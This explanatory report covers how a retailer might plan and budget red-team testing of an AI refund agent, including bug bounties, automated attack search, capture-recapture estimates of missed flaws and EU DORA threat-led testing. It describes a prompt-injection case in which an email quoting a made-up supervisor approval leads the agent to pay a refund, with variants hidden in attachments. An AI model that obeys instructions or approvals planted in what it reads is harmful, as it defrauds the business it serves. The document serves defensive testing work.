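Some tests may not be worth running on a particular model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models can often understand encoded instructions that smaller ones don't. If the retailer rents a small model, testing encoded attacks is probably a waste of time, but it becomes worthwhile if the supplier switches to a larger model.

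A month without bounty reports could mean that few people attacked the system or that many tried and failed. Estimating how much time participants spent could help the retailer tell which. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives such an estimate for a programme that received 113 jailbreak reports through the bounty platform HackerOne. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each participant was active, then used a survey of participants to estimate how many hours a block represented. They caution that people may have overstated their hours.

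None of the six engagements examines the model's internals, so the programme would probably miss a backdoor. The retailer can ask the supplier what white-box tests it has run, but has to take the answer largely on trust.

### What half the budget buys

Suppose the company cuts the budget to 100 days. It keeps the small engagements whole and cuts the large ones, because halving every engagement would ruin some of the small ones. For example, if the staff usually take eight days to notice a fraud, a ten-day drill can measure this, but a five-day drill can show only that they take longer than five.

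| Engagement | Full budget | Half budget | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | 10 days | 10 days | Nothing |
| Expert tests | 60 days | 30 days | The second team |
| Automated search | 80 days | 30 days | Six runs out of seven |
| Replay suite | 20 days | 20 days | Nothing |
| Bug bounty | 20 days | None | Reports from strangers |
| Fraud drill | 10 days | 10 days | Nothing |

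Most of the search's budget goes to staff time. The program takes 20 days a year to set up and maintain, and staff spend another 60 sorting its successful emails into distinct flaws. Running it weekly instead of nightly would cut the sorting to about nine days and the total to about 30. But a flaw that each run has a 5 per cent chance of finding would then go unfound for an average of 137 days instead of 19.5, according to the earlier formula for time unfound.

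Without the bounty, a stranger who finds a flaw has less reason to report it and may use it or post it online. An email address for reporting flaws, with no reward, would still bring in some of these reports and would take a few hours' work a month.

The loss of the second expert team is harder to see. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second would have found 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The smaller programme misses 18 flaws that the full one would have found. The company also can't use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

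### How findings pass between engagements

The engagements are more useful together if testers in each one use findings from the others. Suppose an expert tester writes an email quoting a made-up earlier exchange in which a supervisor approves a refund. The agent treats the exchange as real and pays the refund. Nobody at the company had thought of this kind of failure, so the nightly search had never covered it.

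The company first has to decide whether the result breaks a rule. After its own campaigns, OpenAI checks whether each example violates an existing policy or calls for a new one. A forged approval is clearly fraud, but the testers also got a refund by exaggerating how late a parcel was, and the retailer may decide to tolerate that. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations don't have to address every risk a red team identifies, though they benefit from knowing about it.

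The in-house team then gives the forged approval to the search program as a starting point. The program writes 2,000 variations, of which 300 work, including some that hide the approval in an attached document. Most of the 300 exploit the same flaw in different words. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to avoid counting them all as discoveries. It scores a program's novelty by how far its attacks differ from the starting examples and from published ones, and separately measures how often an attack works when repeated.

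The engineers change the refund tool so that it looks for approvals in the company's database and ignores anything written in an email. The team gives the engineers 150 of the successful emails and keeps the other 150 back to check the repair. If the new version stops the first group but not the second, the engineers have probably blocked particular wordings instead of the trick itself.

Forty of the emails then go into the replay suite, along with forty honest ones that mention real approvals. The suite runs after every change to check that the repair still works and that honest customers still get their money. OpenAI similarly turns data from its campaigns into automated tests that it can repeat on later versions.

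One round of red teaming may not be enough, because a repair can create new risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. They suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continually, may do more than a single round to make attacks harder.

Finally, outsiders check the company's claim that no text in an email or attachment can trigger a refund without an approval in the database. They receive the claim and the application's code but not the stored emails, because seeing those might lead them to repeat what the company has already tried.

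If the outsiders find nothing, how much this proves depends on how likely they were to break a bad repair and how likely they were to break a good one. (A good repair may still fail occasionally.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of such evidence. If each trial breaks a bad repair with probability *q*₁ and a good one with probability *q*₀, then *n* independent trials without a success multiply the odds that the repair is good by

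[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]^*n*.

| Test that finds nothing | *q*₁ (bad repair) | *q*₀ (good repair) | Odds of a good repair multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, common failure | 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 520 prompts, rare failure | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| One expert campaign that separates good from bad | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| One expert campaign that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |

A large set of prompts can give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. At the rarer failure rates, it would take about 4,400 prompts to match the evidence from the better expert campaign. The two campaigns break bad repairs at the same rate, but the second team's failure to break a repair would be much weaker evidence that the repair is good, because that team would also have broken most good repairs.

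Kaur chose the rates for the expert campaigns as illustrations and did not measure them for any real team. The formula also treats trials as independent, but the forty forged approvals in the replay suite all use the same trick, so they are closer to one trial than to forty.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The retailer can use the two expert teams' lists to estimate how many flaws neither team found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of animal populations. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and let them go, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers adapted it to inspections, in which several people separately read the same document or code and list its defects. The defects that two readers both report correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

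The second team's 30 flaws serve as a sample of all the flaws in the agent. The first team had found 12 of those 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all flaws, its list of 40 implies a total of 100. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. The overlap is small enough for chance to affect this estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 65 to 130 flaws in total, or 7 to 72 unfound. Even at the low end of that range some flaws remain, so the company shouldn't treat 58 repairs as the end of the work.

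The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The flaws stay the same until both teams have finished. If the company repaired ten of the first team's flaws before the second team started, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would rise to about 120.
- The teams don't share notes or divide the work between them.
- Every flaw is equally easy to find.
- Someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. If the company lumps different flaws together, the overlap will look too large.

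The third assumption is almost never true, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, and each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team will find 35 flaws, and 18.5 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66. The company would believe that about 15 flaws remained to be found, when there were about 48.

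Similar teams make this worse, because they find the same flaws easy to spot. Two teams of security specialists may both find every forged approval and both miss a sad story that persuades the agent to make an exception to its rules. The retailer could instead hire one team of security specialists and one of former fraud investigators. But if the two teams have almost nothing in common, the estimate can be too high. With only four shared flaws, lists of the same lengths would give an estimate of 300.

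Whichever two teams are chosen, the estimate leaves out flaws that neither could have found. Both expert teams have black-box access to the model, so the estimated 42 flaws do not include hidden behaviour that only white-box testing would reveal. The figure covers the flaws this kind of engagement could find if it ran much longer.

The number of remaining flaws is also a poor guide to how often customers will run into them. To estimate that, statisticians use the Good-Turing method, which gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to the situations a machine learning system encounters in use. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 20,000 ordinary test emails produce eight kinds of failure that each appear once, the chance that the next email causes a new kind of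 failure is about 8 in 20,000, or one in 2,500. An agent that answers 3,000 emails a day would at first produce roughly one new kind of failure a day.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the same chance. The bound remains valid however often testers check it during a test, so a team could keep testing until it was low enough and then stop. In one experiment that sorted failures with a different set of categories, the bound held more often than the guaranteed 95 per cent of the time. Such estimates suit accidental failures better than fraud, because a fraudster doesn't send ordinary emails.

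### Threat-led testing in EU financial law

The retailer could choose its own combination of engagements, but the law partly fixes the combination for large European banks. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 (DORA) requires certain financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates attackers who pose a realistic threat to that company. DORA's Articles 26 and 27 contain the main rules, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the details.

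| Axis | Rule |
|---|---|
| Access | Testers begin with intelligence about the company; its control team can give them more information or access if they get stuck |
| Performer | Internal or external testers, with limits on internal ones |
| Automation | Left open |
| Lifecycle stage | Live production systems that support critical or important functions |
| Cadence | At least every three years, unless the authority asks for more or fewer tests |

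A company that uses internal testers must bring in external ones every three tests. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, interprets this in *DORA* as requiring external testers for every third test. At one test every three years, nine years could pass between tests by outsiders. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so adding one outsider doesn't satisfy the rule. Significant banks, the large ones that the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

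Internal testers need the authority's approval, and the company must prevent conflicts of interest. The specialists who research likely attackers must come from outside the company, even when the testers are internal. This stops a company from choosing only the threats that its staff already know how to handle.

DORA combines these tests with more frequent ones, using both fixed intervals and event triggers. Companies must run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical or important functions. Central securities depositories, which hold securities, and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade, must also check for vulnerabilities before they deploy new or existing software.

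In a threat-led test, research on likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, after which the company selects at least three scenarios. At most one may be based on a threat that is not yet known to exist. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team, senior management and the people running the test know about it.

If the testers can't get past a defence, the control team can give them what the European Commission calls a "leg-up", such as a password or a connection to the internal network. The testers can then move on to the next defence instead of spending the remaining weeks on the first.

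Afterwards, the control team tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks, the testers and defenders replay the attack together and try some of the steps the testers could not complete. The company must also write a plan that gives the cause of each finding, the proposed repair and who is responsible for it. The authority then confirms that the test followed the rules, but does not certify that the company is secure.

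A test on live systems can crash a service or damage data, so the rules require a risk assessment beforehand, weekly progress reports and someone with the power to suspend the work. The testers must also remove any malicious software they installed.

### What carries over to AI models

Leg-ups would be useful in tests of AI systems because they deal with the conflict between deep access and short deadlines. Testers could start with a customer's account and be let past a classifier only if they failed to beat it within a set time. The report would have to record each leg-up, because any later success would show only what an attacker who had already beaten the classifier could do.

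Tests of the staff who review accounts at an AI developer can also be secret. A minimum of 12 weeks would give testers three times as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

DORA also lets several financial companies test a shared technology supplier together if separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers. Retailers that rent the same model could make a similar arrangement. A single retailer has little influence over the supplier, but a group might obtain grey-box access and share the cost of using it.

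The three-year interval is too long for AI models, which developers replace much more often. Results for an old model may not apply to the new one, even if the developer trained both in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can have different weaknesses. Average scores can hide these differences. In one part of the study, twelve models had similar average vulnerability rates, between 46 and 51 per cent before correction for a judge that overcounted successes.

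The rule on live systems applies only partly to AI developers. They can attack an exact copy of a model without affecting any customers, whereas a bank can't easily build a copy of its whole organisation. AI developers need the live system mainly to test people, monitoring and the connections to other software.

Threat-led tests also rely on knowledge of past attackers. Banks have decades of experience with thieves, but some of the harms that worry AI developers have never happened, so a limit of one speculative scenario would exclude much of what they want to test. Success is also harder to define. Testers at a bank aim for agreed targets, such as control of a payment system, and the retailer can check whether money left its account, but there is no such simple check for whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous.

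Even a test after every new model would be hard to fit into DORA's timetable. Four weeks of research, 12 weeks of attacks and up to ten weeks before the replay add up to half a year. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model every four months, the tested model will have been replaced before the defenders finish learning from the test. A long, secret test is therefore best aimed at the parts that change slowly, such as the refund tool, the limits on payments and the staff who review them. The nightly search can test each new model as it arrives.
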